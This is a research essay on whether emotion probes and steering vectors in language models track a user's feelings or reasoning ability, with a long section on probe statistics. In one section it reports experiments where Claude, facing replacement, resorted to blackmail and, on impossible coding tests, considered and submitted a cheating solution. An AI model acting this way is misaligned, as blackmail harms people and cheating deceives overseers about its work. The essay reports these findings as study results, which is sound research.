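The most detailed evidence on this question comes from Sofroniew and colleagues, who built each emotion vector by comparing stories about one emotion with stories about all 171. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes their method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories about each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200. The researchers recorded hidden states about two thirds of the way through the model's layers and averaged them from the 50th token onward, since the emotion might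 not be clear before then. They also removed from the vectors enough of the main directions of neutral text to account for 50 percent of that text's variation.

The "desperate" vector captures what 1,200 stories about desperate characters have in common. Those characters differ from story to story, and none is a user talking to a chatbot. Nothing in this procedure makes the vector encode who is desperate, so a researcher who applies it to a user's message can't assume that the reading refers to the user.

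The vectors respond to more than emotion words. Hollowell repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, an open model, and ran the resulting vectors on ordinary documents. When a document contained the name of the emotion, the strongest reading fell on that word only 6.1 percent of the time. At least 52 percent of the vectors had their strongest readings on tokens that don't express a concept. The word with the highest reading is therefore a poor guide to whose emotion the model has represented.

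### The same map of emotions without a user

Similar emotions have similar vectors, and the 171 vectors form recognizable families. In Gemma, as in Claude, the vectors vary most along a direction that corresponds to how pleasant an emotion is. This direction accounted for 26.7 percent of the variation, close to the figure for Claude, and correlated with people's ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The second direction correlated with arousal at 0.67, almost the same as in Claude, but Hollowell doesn't count this as replicated because it held only in late layers and with all 171 emotions. The families were also somewhat unstable, since about a third of the emotions changed groups when Hollowell reran the clustering from a different random start.

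Hollowell used the base version of Gemma, which Google had not yet trained to act as a chatbot. This model had no assistant role, and so no user to track, but it had much the same map of emotions. Part of the map was present even in Gemma's token embeddings, before any layer had combined the words. The correlation there was already 0.48 for pleasantness but only 0.18 for arousal. An orderly map of emotions is therefore not evidence that a model tracks its user's emotions.

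Models also seem to arrange emotions in much the same way regardless of who feels them. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), the arrangement in models' answers stayed largely the same when questions began "Consider a person who..." instead of "Imagine you are a person who...". A few models judged distressing situations as less effortful, unpleasant or unfair when they happened to someone else. These results come from what the models wrote rather than their hidden states, but they fit the idea that a model uses the same concept of guilt, for example, for anyone who feels guilty.

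### An emotion for the moment

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the vectors as "local", meaning that they reflect the emotion most relevant to what the model is writing or about to write, not a mood that lasts through the conversation. If Claude writes a story, the readings follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own when the story ends. (The researchers use the term "emotions" for patterns that shape Claude's behavior and take no position on whether it feels anything.) In the example of the play, the "desperate" reading would probably rise while Claude rewrote the king's speech and fall when it asked the user whether the new version worked.

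In one of their experiments, the same vector tracked the desperation of two different characters. Claude played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, and learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The "desperate" vector first became active as Claude read the executive's emails begging a colleague to keep quiet. It became active again as Claude considered its own position, and spiked when Claude noted that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. The vector's activity returned to normal once Claude went back to routine emails.

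An early, unreleased version of Claude blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of the test scenarios. Steering toward "desperate" increased that rate, and steering toward "calm" reduced it. Steering therefore shows that the model uses the vector to determine the assistant's behavior, but doesn't show whether it records the user's state.

In programming tests with impossible requirements, the "desperate" reading rose each time Claude failed, peaked when it considered cheating, and fell after its cheating solution passed. As with the Tylenol messages, attributing the reading to the user would be a mistake, since the user might have calmly asked for a faster way to add up a list of numbers. A reading could also miss a user's distress. If a user wrote "I am desperate" and then asked for train times, the reading might be low on the second message because the timetable has become the relevant subject.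 The model can still retrieve the earlier words through attention, so a low reading doesn't mean that it has lost the information.

The vectors came mostly from learning to predict text, but Anthropic's later training of the model to be Claude changed when they became active. It increased the readings for "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and reduced those for intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". A researcher who saw a "gloomy" reading would have to work out how much came from the user and how much from the character Anthropic had trained.

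### The user's emotion and the assistant's

The study offers evidence that Claude separates emotions by speaker. *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament*, a commentary on the study, reports that the researchers found distinct emotion representations for the present speaker and the other speaker. The user is the present speaker during their own message and becomes the other speaker once Claude starts to reply, so a tool for reading the user's emotion would need to switch representations at the end of the message.

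This is a form of ownership, and it could help a model tell a furious user from a furious reply. It doesn't show how the model would represent "My sister is desperate", because the sister isn't speaking. A representation of the present speaker's emotion might correctly register little desperation, or it might respond to any desperation in the speaker's words. Researchers would have to test sentences about other people to find out.

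In an independent, partial replication on Llama 3.3 70B, most results resembled those for Claude, but the separation between speakers differed a good deal. At the assistant position, where the reply begins, the correlation between the readings and the user's emotion was r = 0.63 in Llama and 0.11 in Claude.

This kind of correlation compares two readings from each of many conversations, one for the user's emotion and one at the assistant position. It is 1 if the second reading always rises in exact proportion to the first, and 0 if there is no straight-line relationship between them. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one reading that a straight line could predict from the other, which is about 40 percent for Llama and 1 percent for Claude. A probe at the assistant position would therefore reveal something about the user's emotion in Llama and almost nothing in Claude,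 at least if the researcher used the same emotion vector for both readings.

That last condition matters because Claude's reply can depend on the user's emotion without matching it. When a user says, "Everything is just terrible right now," the "loving" vector becomes active before and during Claude's sympathetic reply. If sadness in users regularly produced "loving" readings in Claude, a correlation between "sad" in the user and "sad" in the assistant wouldn't show this. The figure of 0.11 is therefore good evidence that Claude doesn't copy the user's emotion into its reply, but not that Claude ignores that emotion.

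Llama's higher correlation also has three possible explanations. Llama may be preparing a reply that mirrors the user's mood. It may keep the user's emotion available at that position for use in choosing a reply. Or the vectors may respond to the general tone of the conversation, whoever is speaking. Only the second would mean that Llama keeps a record of the user. Swapping the user's emotion with another person's while keeping the general tone the same would help distinguish the second explanation from the third.

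*Trait Vectors and Tonal Mimicry in Multi-Turn Conversations* provides some support for mirroring. In an exploratory experiment, a simulated user talking to a 14-billion-parameter model expressed a trait such as cheerfulness more and more strongly. The model's hidden states while it replied tended to move toward the same trait.

But models don't mirror all emotions equally. Bollepally and colleagues had Llama 3.2 3B reply briefly, as a medical assistant, to 200 messages expressing ten emotions. They then measured how closely the hidden states for each message and each reply aligned with the direction for the user's emotion. Average cosine similarity fell from 0.239 for the messages to 0.125 for the replies. It fell most for "furious" (by 0.269) and "angry" (by 0.229), but rose by 0.070 for "grateful". Gratitude was the closest match for 85 percent of the replies to grateful users, while devastation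 was never the closest match for replies to devastated users.

These results are compatible with a high correlation between the user's and assistant's readings. If every reading in the reply were half the reading in the message, the average would fall by half but the correlation would be 1. The model may have detected the user's anger even if the anger reading drops in the reply, since a good reply to a furious person usually isn't furious. While writing the reply, the model gave each emotional token in the message 1.89 times as much attention as each of the message's other tokens, which fits the idea that it looks up the emotion as needed. However, the researchers identified emotional tokens by their similarity to the emotion's direction, which would also pick out words about someone else's emotion, such as a sister's desperation.

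### What the sender wants

A person who says "I made a birdhouse" might want praise or criticism. Either wish belongs to the sender, so a probe that detects it might seem to measure the user's state more directly than a probe for emotion does. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether hidden states differ between these two purposes, which the paper calls recognition and evaluation.

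Kwon wrote pairs of messages about 60 objects. The messages in each pair differed only in their openings. One began, "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one," and the other, "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish." Both ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The probe read the hidden state just before the model would start its reply.

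The probe can still use the wording of the openings even though the endings are identical, because attention carries information from earlier words to later positions. Kwon showed this with openings that had distinctive vocabulary. A probe classified those messages perfectly even at layer 6 of Qwen2.5-3B, where little processing has taken place. For the main test, Kwon therefore used eight differently worded openings for each purpose. The probe was trained on seven pairs of openings and tested on messages that used the eighth.

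On these new openings, a classifier based on word counts scored 0.48, about chance. The probe scored 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24. It also reached 1.00 in five other models. The table shows this result alongside those of Kwon's later tests, some of which left the sender's purpose unstated.

| What the probe had to distinguish | Models | Wording baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
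| Recognition or evaluation, stated | 6 | 0.46–0.48 | 1.00 |
| Recognition or evaluation, with an explicit request in both versions | 4 | 0.69 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Recognition or evaluation, implied by the situation | 6 | 0.65 | 0.87–0.95 |
| Venting or wanting a solution, stated | 2 | 0.79 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Wanting support or wanting help, implied | 6 | 0.57 | 0.71–0.86 |

The second row tests whether the probe had learned only to spot requests, since "be blunt" is a request and "I'm proud of this one" isn't. Here the sender who wanted recognition also made a request, such as "please just celebrate this with me". In the third row, the sender said the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going in a portfolio. A present is a warmer subject than a portfolio, so Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. Its accuracy was 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.83 in Qwen2.5-3B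 (chance is 0.50). Warmth therefore doesn't explain the whole result, but the direction for intent seems to change with the subject.

Kwon calls the representation "surface-independent", which claims slightly more than the tests show. Static word vectors like Barenholtz's would connect "flaws" with "critique", which a word counter treats as unrelated. They are an important baseline to add because the tests use only eight pairs of openings. The results for implied purposes are harder to explain by word meanings, though the probe's advantage there is also smaller.

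The models' replies often did not match the purpose that the probe detected. When a sender wanted only recognition, Qwen2.5-3B left out feedback 65 percent of the time. Steering raised this to 98 percent, and an explicit instruction in the prompt raised it to 93 percent. Three of the six models had this problem, while replies from the other three usually matched the sender's wish anyway. When a message said that the writer wanted to vent and not to get advice, Qwen2.5-3B's replies followed this 70 percent of the time, although the probe always identified the purpose correctly. For the choice between support and help, random directions changed the replies about as much as the learned one did, so Kwon claims only that the purpose is decodable.

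Even this probe doesn't show whether the model ties the wish to the user. In Kwon's examples, the wish expressed is always the user's own, so a probe could succeed just by detecting that someone wants praise. A message such as "My brother wants you to be blunt about this birdhouse, but I'd just like you to celebrate it with me" would test whether the probe picks out the user's wish.

### Softer judgments for the user

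Models' replies give more direct evidence that it matters whose emotion it is. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they had behaved badly. In one post, a juror recognized the defendant as a bully from college but kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction.

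The researchers gave each model every post in two settings. In the first, they asked for comments on "the narrator's actions", so the narrator seemed to be a third party, and took the majority verdict across five wordings of the request. In the second, they sent the post as a message from the user, with no instruction. When the first verdict was that the narrator was in the wrong, the reply to the user dropped that judgment between 27.7 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3 percent (Llama 3.3 70B) of the time. Changes from a favorable judgment to a critical one were rare (4 percent for Llama, for example).

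Besides ownership, these settings differ in that only the first contains a request for an evaluation. A model might leave out a verdict in the second because nobody asked for one, not because the conduct was the user's. Asking "Was this wrong?" in both settings, about "my" conduct and "my neighbor's", would isolate ownership better.

*What Did They Mean?* (2026) compared first-person and third-person accounts of similar ambiguous situations. Models adopted the narrator's interpretation in 13 of 36 replies (36 percent) to first-person accounts and 7 of 36 (19 percent) to third-person accounts. The difference is in the same direction, but with so few replies it could easily be due to chance.

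Li and colleagues then added information about the user's mood, such as a note that the user had been feeling sad lately, and the models dropped more of their critical judgments. The missing request for a verdict can't explain this increase, because the comparison was between replies to the user with and without the note. Loneliness had the largest effect, raising the share of judgments dropped by 12.9 percentage points on average, and distress raised it by 10.3 points. Even joy, which had the smallest effect, raised it by 7.8 points, so most of the increase seems to come from mentioning the user's feelings at all, with loneliness adding about 5 points.

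On 400 posts expressing unpopular opinions, negative moods mostly made the models avoid taking a position. Where GPT-4o had disagreed with the opinion when judging it independently, a note that the user was distressed increased the share of noncommittal replies by 57.9 points, and anger increased it by 63.2 points. Claude changed very little on these posts. But on the posts about conflicts, the share of critical judgments it dropped was 16 points higher when users themselves had said earlier in the conversation that they were distressed. Claude's reply to that disclosure also stayed in the conversation, so Claude may partly have been continuing in the same sympathetic tone.

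These experiments show that models respond to cues about whose conduct is under discussion and how the user feels, but not where or how the models represent this. A model might combine "lonely" and "user" into one representation and use it in replying. But a general signal of loneliness, not tied to anyone, could also make the reply gentler. The researchers didn't test a note saying that the user's sister had been lonely, and doing so would have helped to distinguish these cases. Even then, a difference in the replies would show that the model had at some point used information about who was lonely, but not which hidden states contained it.

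*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies beliefs instead of emotions, but similar methods might show whether a model ties an emotion to the user. Models answered multiple-choice questions preceded by either "I believe the right answer is..." or "They believe the right answer is...", always with a wrong answer. They agreed with the wrong answer more often when the belief was the user's. A layer-by-layer comparison of hidden states showed that the first-person version changed the models' processing more, mainly in the final layers. The same methods showed no clear internal difference between a user's claim to be a beginner and a claim to be an expert, and these claims hardly affected the answers. Because the methods don't show a difference for every change in the prompt, the difference they showed between the first-person and third-person versions is more informative.

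Researchers could compare "I am desperate and my sister is calm" with "I am calm and my sister is desperate". The two sentences contain the same words, so single-word counts can't distinguish them. A probe for the user's emotion would have to give different readings for the two, and do the same for relatives and emotions that weren't in its training data. Researchers could then copy the relevant hidden states from the second sentence into the first. If those states encode who is desperate, the model's reply should change from asking what the user needs to suggesting how the user might help the sister.

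## What a cross-validated accuracy or a PCA plot can show

No published study appears to have probed venting messages for both the writer's emotional state and cognitive ability. The closest work is *Systematic Evaluation of Auto-Encoding and Large Language Model Representations* (Singh, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2025). It used 10,108 messages from 120 US service workers, who answered up to three times a day when a phone app asked how they were feeling. The researchers averaged each language model's representations of a message's tokens, then used ridge regression (linear regression with an L2 penalty) to predict the workers' self-ratings and questionnaire scores in ten-fold cross-validation. With Llama 3 8B, the average correlation between predicted and reported scores was 0.57 for mental health, 0.46 for mood and 0.27 for personality. None of the measures tested reasoning or memory, and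 the workers were answering a question rather than venting.

Other studies cover only part of the question. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) trained probes at every layer on mental health conversations, but its labels describe the model's reply, not the user. *Modeling Multi-Dimensional Cognitive States in Large Language Models under Cognitive Crowding* covers emotion, thinking style, stance and intention, but thinking style doesn't measure cognitive ability, since a capable person can have any style.

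Suppose a researcher collects 40 venting texts, 20 from people who reported being distressed and 20 from people who were only mildly annoyed. The language model, like Llama 3 8B, has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each layer. The researcher takes one hidden state per text at each layer and trains a linear probe to separate the two groups.

### Why a perfect fit to the training texts is empty

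On the texts it was trained on, the probe can always be 100 percent accurate. Put the 40 hidden states from one layer in a table H with 40 rows and 4,096 columns, and write the labels as a list y of +1s and −1s. The researcher needs weights w that satisfy:

Hw = y

This is a set of 40 equations with 4,096 unknowns. It has a solution for every y as long as no text's hidden state is a weighted sum of the others, a condition that 40 different messages will almost always meet. One solution is w = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹y.

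The argument applies whatever the labels mean. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to divide 40 texts into two groups, and a linear probe can reproduce all of them. For example, it could perfectly separate the texts that the researcher saved on even-numbered days from the rest. Compressing the hidden states does little to prevent this. A probe with a constant term b can fit every labeling with 39 numbers per text, and half of them with 19.

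A strong L2 penalty may stop the probe from fitting the training texts perfectly, and it often improves predictions for new texts. But even with the penalty, accuracy on the training texts isn't evidence of how well the probe predicts new ones.

### What 32 out of 40 is worth

Suppose the researcher picks layer 16 in advance, runs five-fold cross-validation and finds that the probe is right on 32 of the 40 texts, or 80 percent. The 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 65 to 90 percent, so the probe is very likely better than chance, but it could be mediocre or very good. Even a perfect score on a small test leaves a wide range. The Python expertise probe was right on 20 out of 20, which is compatible with a true accuracy of 83 percent.

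The interval also treats the 40 predictions as independent. They aren't quite, because any two of the five probes share most of their training texts, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. Repeating the cross-validation with different random folds averages out variation from how the texts were split, but not from which 40 people supplied them. The researcher would need roughly 250 texts to narrow the margin to about 5 percentage points either way.

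Showing that the probe beats a wording baseline is harder still. Suppose the baseline gets 28 of the same 40 texts right. The probe might be right on eight texts that the baseline misses and wrong on four that the baseline gets right. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen 39 percent of the time. A sample that can show that the probe beats chance may therefore be far too small to show that it beats the baseline, which is the comparison that matters for the dispute over wording.

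### Choosing the best of 32 layers

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the best one. If the hidden states contained no information about distress, each layer's score on 40 examples would behave roughly like 40 coin flips, with an average of 20 correct and a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 3.2. The highest of 32 independent scores would average 26.5 correct, or 66 percent, which is about two standard deviations above 20.

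The researcher's best layer would get at least 27 correct (68 percent) almost half the time, and at least 28 correct 23 percent of the time, so the choice of layer could easily explain a result of 68 percent. A score of 32 (80 percent) would appear in any layer only about 0.3 percent of the time, so the choice of layer can't plausibly explain the whole of that result.

Real layers aren't independent, because each one adds to the hidden state it receives. If the 32 layers amounted to five independent attempts, the best score would average 59 percent by chance. But researchers usually vary other settings too. Three ways of pooling tokens and five penalty strengths at each layer make 480 combinations, and the best of 480 independent attempts would average more than 29 correct out of 40 (72.5 percent) by chance.

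Nested cross-validation removes this bias by making the choice without the texts that provide the final score. With the 40 venting texts, it would work like this:

1. Set aside 8 texts and divide the other 32 into four groups of 8.
2. For every combination of layer and penalty, train on three of these groups and score on the fourth, until each group has had its turn.
3. Choose the combination with the best average, retrain it on all 32 texts, and score it once on the 8 texts set aside.
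4. Repeat with a different 8 texts set aside, until all 40 have received one prediction.

With 32 layers and five penalties, steps 1 to 4 require training 3,200 small probes for the selection alone, which takes little compute once the researcher has stored the hidden states. The five rounds may choose different layers, so the final accuracy describes the whole procedure, including the search, rather than any single layer.

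Bollepally and colleagues used a simpler version that works well with more data. They split their accounts of emotional events once, made every choice using only the training part, and scored each selected probe once on the other 800 accounts. With a test set that large, the 95 percent interval around their 63.6 percent accuracy is about 3 points either way.

Keeman's experiment was much closer in size to the invented one. The 80 texts with emotion words included only 10 for each emotion, so in five-fold cross-validation each probe learned an emotion from eight examples. Keeman reported the peak layer for each model, but searching the layers can't explain AUROCs of 0.999 or 1.000, which are far beyond what luck would produce. The peak was layer 18 in the base version of Llama 3 8B and layer 32 in the instruction-tuned version, both with an AUROC of 1.000. When scores are this close to the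 maximum, tiny differences decide which layer comes first, so the two peaks aren't evidence that the models process emotion at different depths.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures how well the same procedure would do if the labels were meaningless. The researcher randomly reassigns the 20 "distressed" and 20 "annoyed" labels among the texts, repeats the entire analysis, and records the accuracy. After many shuffles, the p-value is:

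p = (1 + shuffles that do at least as well) / (1 + all shuffles)

If 2 of 1,000 label shuffles reach 32 correct predictions, p is 3/1,001, or 0.003. This permutation test doesn't require the predictions to be independent, and it accounts for the choice of layer if every shuffle repeats that choice. If the researcher picks the best layer using the real labels and then shuffles only at that layer, the p-value will be too small.

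*What Comes Through*, a post on a personal website, describes an even smaller experiment. It used 13 texts, 3,584 numbers per hidden state and 28 layers, and predicted how pleasant the scenario in each text was. In leave-one-out cross-validation, where each text is predicted by a probe trained on the other 12, the best layer reached an R² of 0.90. None of 200 shuffles reached a comparable R². The smallest p-value that 200 shuffles can produce is 1/201, which matches the reported p < 0.005. The test accounts for picking the best layer only if each shuffle also searched all 28. With only 13 texts, a few that happen to combine pleasant events with a particular style could greatly affect the R².

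A small p-value means that the labels are related to something in the hidden states. Word counts or message length could pass the same test even if the model did not represent the user's distress.

The relationship may also be too weak to use. *Can machine learning predict PTSD symptoms from trauma narratives* fine-tuned two language models to predict children's symptom scores from their accounts of traumatic events. Predicted and actual scores had a correlation of about 0.12, with p = 0.01 for one of the models, but R² was −0.05 for one model and −0.23 for the other. A negative R² means the predictions were further off than guessing the average score for every child. Correlation doesn't penalize predictions that are consistently too high or too spread out, so it can be positive even when the predictions are useless in practice.

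### Texts that share an author, a topic or a template

Cross-validation can overstate how well a probe will do on new texts if the test texts resemble the training texts in ways that new texts won't, such as having the same authors. Suppose eight people wrote the 40 venting texts, and each wrote five on a single day that was either bad or merely annoying. With random folds, the training set would include other texts by the author of nearly every test text. A probe could learn that the person who writes "tbh" and complains about buses was distressed, and classify that person's other texts correctly without detecting distress.

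In Singh and colleagues' data, differences between people accounted for 29.5 percent of the variation in how pleasant workers felt from one message to the next, and 54.7 percent of the variation in daily stress. A program that recognized each worker perfectly and always predicted that worker's average would therefore reach a correlation of √0.295, or 0.54, for pleasantness and √0.547, or 0.74, for stress, even though it would give the same answer on a worker's best and worst days. For the measures that varied most over time, the models in the study averaged correlations of 0.34 to 0.39, so recognizing workers could in principle contribute more to those correlations than reading their moods. Singh and colleagues balanced the outcomes across folds, but that alone doesn't keep each worker's messages in the same fold.

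Putting all of a person's texts in the same fold fixes this. *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (2025) did so with essays by 120 people. *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* likewise tested its predictions only on speakers who weren't in the training data. Its predictions from short spoken diary entries had rank correlations with the speakers' own ratings of 0.37 for contentment, 0.35 for arousal and 0.24 for sadness. These correlations are modest, but they estimate how well the predictions would work for a new user, which is what a developer would want to know.

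If each of the eight people was in one condition throughout, the sample for telling distressed people from annoyed ones is eight people, not 40 texts. A permutation test would then have to shuffle labels between people. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight people as distressed, and swapping the two labels for everyone gives the same accuracy, so p can't fall below 2/70, or about 0.03, even if the probe is perfect.

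Topics and templates can leak in the same way. If most of the distressed texts are about breakups, the probe can learn breakup vocabulary, and random folds will put breakups in both the training and test sets. Leaving out one topic at a time tests for this. Templates matter when a researcher or a language model generates the texts, because 20 messages may be variations on the same five openings. Garg's wording baseline for true and false statements was right 97 to 99 percent of the time within each set of number comparisons, but it was at chance on translations after training on number comparisons. Random folds within the number comparisons would have made a baseline that used only wording appear to detect truth.

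Leakage can also occur before training. Suppose the researcher uses all 40 texts to find the 20 hidden-state numbers most closely related to distress, then cross-validates a probe on those 20. Even if the hidden state consists of 4,096 independent numbers with no connection to distress, the strongest correlation with the labels across 40 texts will typically be about 0.55 by chance. The cross-validated accuracy will then be far above 50 percent because the test texts helped to select the 20 numbers. To prevent this, every step that learns from data should use only the training folds. Garg fitted PCA on only the training data when compressing one model's hidden states to 64 components, even though PCA ignores the labels.

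### What a PCA plot can miss

A PCA plot shows the directions along which hidden states vary most, so it can miss a distinction that is small but very reliable. For example, each hidden state might consist of only three numbers. The first two each have a standard deviation of 10, for reasons unrelated to distress. The third averages 0 for annoyed texts and 1 for distressed texts, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group.

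An ideal linear classifier would use only the third number, with a cutoff at 0.5. That cutoff is 2.5 standard deviations from each group's average, so if each group's values are normally distributed, the classifier would be right 99.4 percent of the time.

PCA would rank this direction last, because its variance is only 0.29 (0.2² within the groups plus 0.5² from the gap between them), compared with 100 along each of the other two directions. The usual plot of the first two components would leave out only 0.14 percent of the variance but all the information about distress, so distressed and annoyed texts would be mixed together in one round cloud. A plot of the third component would show two separate groups, but researchers seldom plot components that account for so little of the variance.

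Iyer and colleagues found a milder version of this in real models, where probes recovered emotion categories that formed no separate clusters.

The classifier in this example is ideal because it is given the right direction. A probe trained on 40 texts has to find that direction, and in a full-sized hidden state it might fail. Suppose there are 4,095 unrelated directions instead of two, each with a standard deviation of 10. When the researcher compares 20 distressed texts with 20 annoyed ones, the two averages will differ by chance along each of those directions, typically by about 10 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or 3.2. That is three times the real gap of 1. With thousands of accidental differences larger than the real one, the probe would do little better than chance on new texts. When the sample is this small, neither a PCA plot that shows no separation nor a failed probe is good evidence that the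 information is absent.

### Clean plots with the wrong cause

Now suppose that all the distressed texts are about bereavement and all the annoyed ones are about work. The hidden states still have three numbers, but there is no longer a gap along the third direction, so nothing in them reflects distress. The first direction now separates the two topics by 30 units, with a standard deviation of 5 within each topic. It has the largest variance, 250, so PCA puts it first.

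If the researcher colors the points by distress, the plot shows two well-separated groups. A linear classifier is 99.9 percent accurate in cross-validation with random folds, and a permutation test gives a tiny p-value. These results describe the data correctly, but they are all due to topic. Message length could have the same effect if the distressed writers sent 300 words and the annoyed ones sent 30. In a plot of venting and advice-seeking posts, the groups might separate because the venting posts contain "hate" and the advice-seeking posts contain "should", the words that Chi and colleagues found most typical of each.

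The researcher can check for this by coloring the plot by topic, length and author. If one of these fits the groups as well as distress does, the researcher can't tell from the plot which of them explains the grouping. A better remedy is to add texts that break the pattern, such as distressed messages about work and mildly annoyed ones about a funeral. In the example, the points would still form two groups by topic, but each group would contain both distressed and mildly annoyed writers.

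*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) instructed a model to reply to the same set of user messages with each of six emotions: anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. It kept the replies that expressed the intended emotion and plotted the last token's hidden state. At the start, the points for a given message overlapped exactly, because the last input token was the same. In deeper layers, they spread into distinct clusters by emotion. Topic can't explain the clusters, since the messages were the same for every emotion. But the prompt specified the emotion, so the plot shows that the model distinguishes between six instructions about how to write. It doesn't show whether the model would separate six users in different moods, none of whom mentions an emotion.

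### From a balanced test to real users

The invented study has equal numbers of distressed and annoyed writers. A tool that monitors a chatbot's users would face very different proportions. Suppose that 1 percent of users are severely distressed, and that the probe detects 90 percent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 percent of everyone else (its specificity). On a balanced test, it would be 90 percent accurate. Among 10,000 users, it would produce these results:

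| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely distressed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, or 8.3 percent, would be correct. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it compares distressed people with others in pairs, regardless of how rare distress is. Overall accuracy can also be misleading, since a program that never flags anyone would be 99 percent accurate.

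Monitoring every message makes false alarms more common. If errors were independent from message to message, a user who was not distressed would have an 88 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 20 messages.

For half the alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the probe would need a specificity of about 99.1 percent. The 40 venting texts can't establish a specificity that high. Even if the probe flagged none of the 20 annoyed writers, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14 percent, and then at most 7 percent of its alarms would be correct. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.9 percent, the researcher would need to test about 330 texts from people who aren't distressed and get no false alarms. Those texts would also have to resemble what users ordinarily send, including recipes, code and short stories about unhappy people.

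Some uses can be reasonable even when only a small share of alarms are correct. If an alarm only makes the chatbot's tone a little gentler, the 990 mistakes do little harm. They do much more harm if an alarm alerts a stranger or makes the chatbot treat the user as unable to reason.

### Varying emotion and ability separately

In ordinary data, emotion and apparent ability may be so closely correlated that a probe for one also predicts the other. Suppose 16 of the 20 distressed writers left school early, compared with 4 of the 20 annoyed ones. A probe that detects only distress, and does so perfectly, would correctly predict whether a writer left school early in 32 of 40 cases, the same 80 percent as before. Nested folds, author groups and label shuffling wouldn't reveal that the probe was detecting distress rather than schooling.

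In a crossed design, every level of emotion occurs equally often with every level of ability. With ten writers in each of the four combinations, the distress probe would score 50 percent at predicting schooling. Using the same events in every combination also rules out topic as an explanation. The table shows how four messages could describe the same event, a landlord keeping a deposit because of a stain.

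| | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | "He kept $900 for the stain. It's in my move-in photos, so it was there before me." | "He kept $900 for the stain. It's in my move-in photos, so I must have made it." |
| Distressed | "I can't stop shaking. He kept $900 for the stain. It's in my move-in photos, so it was there before me." | "I can't stop shaking. He kept $900 for the stain. It's in my move-in photos, so I must have made it." |

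A real set would need many events and many ways of conveying distress, since a word counter could easily learn "shaking". Existing studies contain most of the parts. Dokme and colleagues kept 900 problems fixed while changing the emotional style, which is half of a crossed design. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) gave six commercial models the same scenarios in cold, neutral and distressed versions. An audit of every version found no emotional expression in the cold and neutral ones and no differences in the key facts. Distress raised the models' endorsement of premature decisions from 27.9 to 41.8 points, as scored by a judge model from a company unrelated to the main judge's.

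*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) filled slots in a template to vary several factors at once, without explicit emotional cues. Its probes used matched pairs, such as a person who sings off-key before either a brilliant performer or one who forgets the words. Two researchers checked the pairs by hand, which is worth copying. They also discarded pairs on which the model's assessment disagreed with the human labels. This may give cleaner training data, but a test set filtered the same way would leave out the model's mistakes and make the probe look more accurate than it is.

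Written examples can only test how a model responds to the reasoning shown in a text. A capable person may write a poorly reasoned message when tired, and a novelist may write one for a character. To study ability itself, researchers would have to recruit people, give them a standardized reasoning test, and have each person write about the same events when calm and when upset. A mildly frustrating task could upset the participants, and they would rate their own mood as they wrote.

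*Lie detection and language models* (Philosophy bear, 2026) uses a database in which 80 people each made four statements: a true and a false claim to like someone, and a true and a false claim to dislike someone. Half of the claims of each kind are false, so the claim alone gives no information about the real feeling. The post reports that a language model could identify the real feeling with up to 94 percent accuracy when it had enough information. An equivalent dataset for distress would include upset people trying to sound fine.

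With the reasoning scores and both sets of texts, researchers could train an ability probe on calm texts and test it on upset texts by new people about new events. They could also train an emotion probe on people with high reasoning scores and test it on people with low ones. They would need to measure accuracy separately for each group, because the errors may fall mostly on one. An ability probe that correctly classified 95 percent of the less able writers when they were upset, but 55 percent of the more able ones, would average 75 percent accuracy while labeling 45 percent of the more able writers as less able.

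The most direct test compares each person's two readings. Lasting ability doesn't change between a calm morning and a frustrating afternoon, so a probe that measures it should give about the same reading for both. If the reading falls, the person may have reasoned less well when upset or may only have written differently, and a short reasoning test in each condition would help to distinguish these. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, raters face the same problem when they consider whether fragmented writing reflects a user's typical style or acute cognitive disruption. The rating guidelines include a warning that many people simply write informally in chats. A rater with only one message has to guess, but the crossed design provides a calm text by the same person for comparison.

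## How well readings from text match people's measured condition

To check a probe's reading against the writer's condition, researchers need information from outside the text, such as a questionnaire, a diagnosis or a test score. Several studies of depression and mood now include such information. Most of the evidence on cognition comes from older adults taking dementia tests.

Some studies train probes on hidden states, while others prompt a language model for an answer or fine-tune it, which changes its weights. Prompting and fine-tuning can show how much a text reveals about its writer, but not whether an ordinary chatbot's hidden states contain that information in a form that a linear probe can read.

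### Written answers about depressive symptoms

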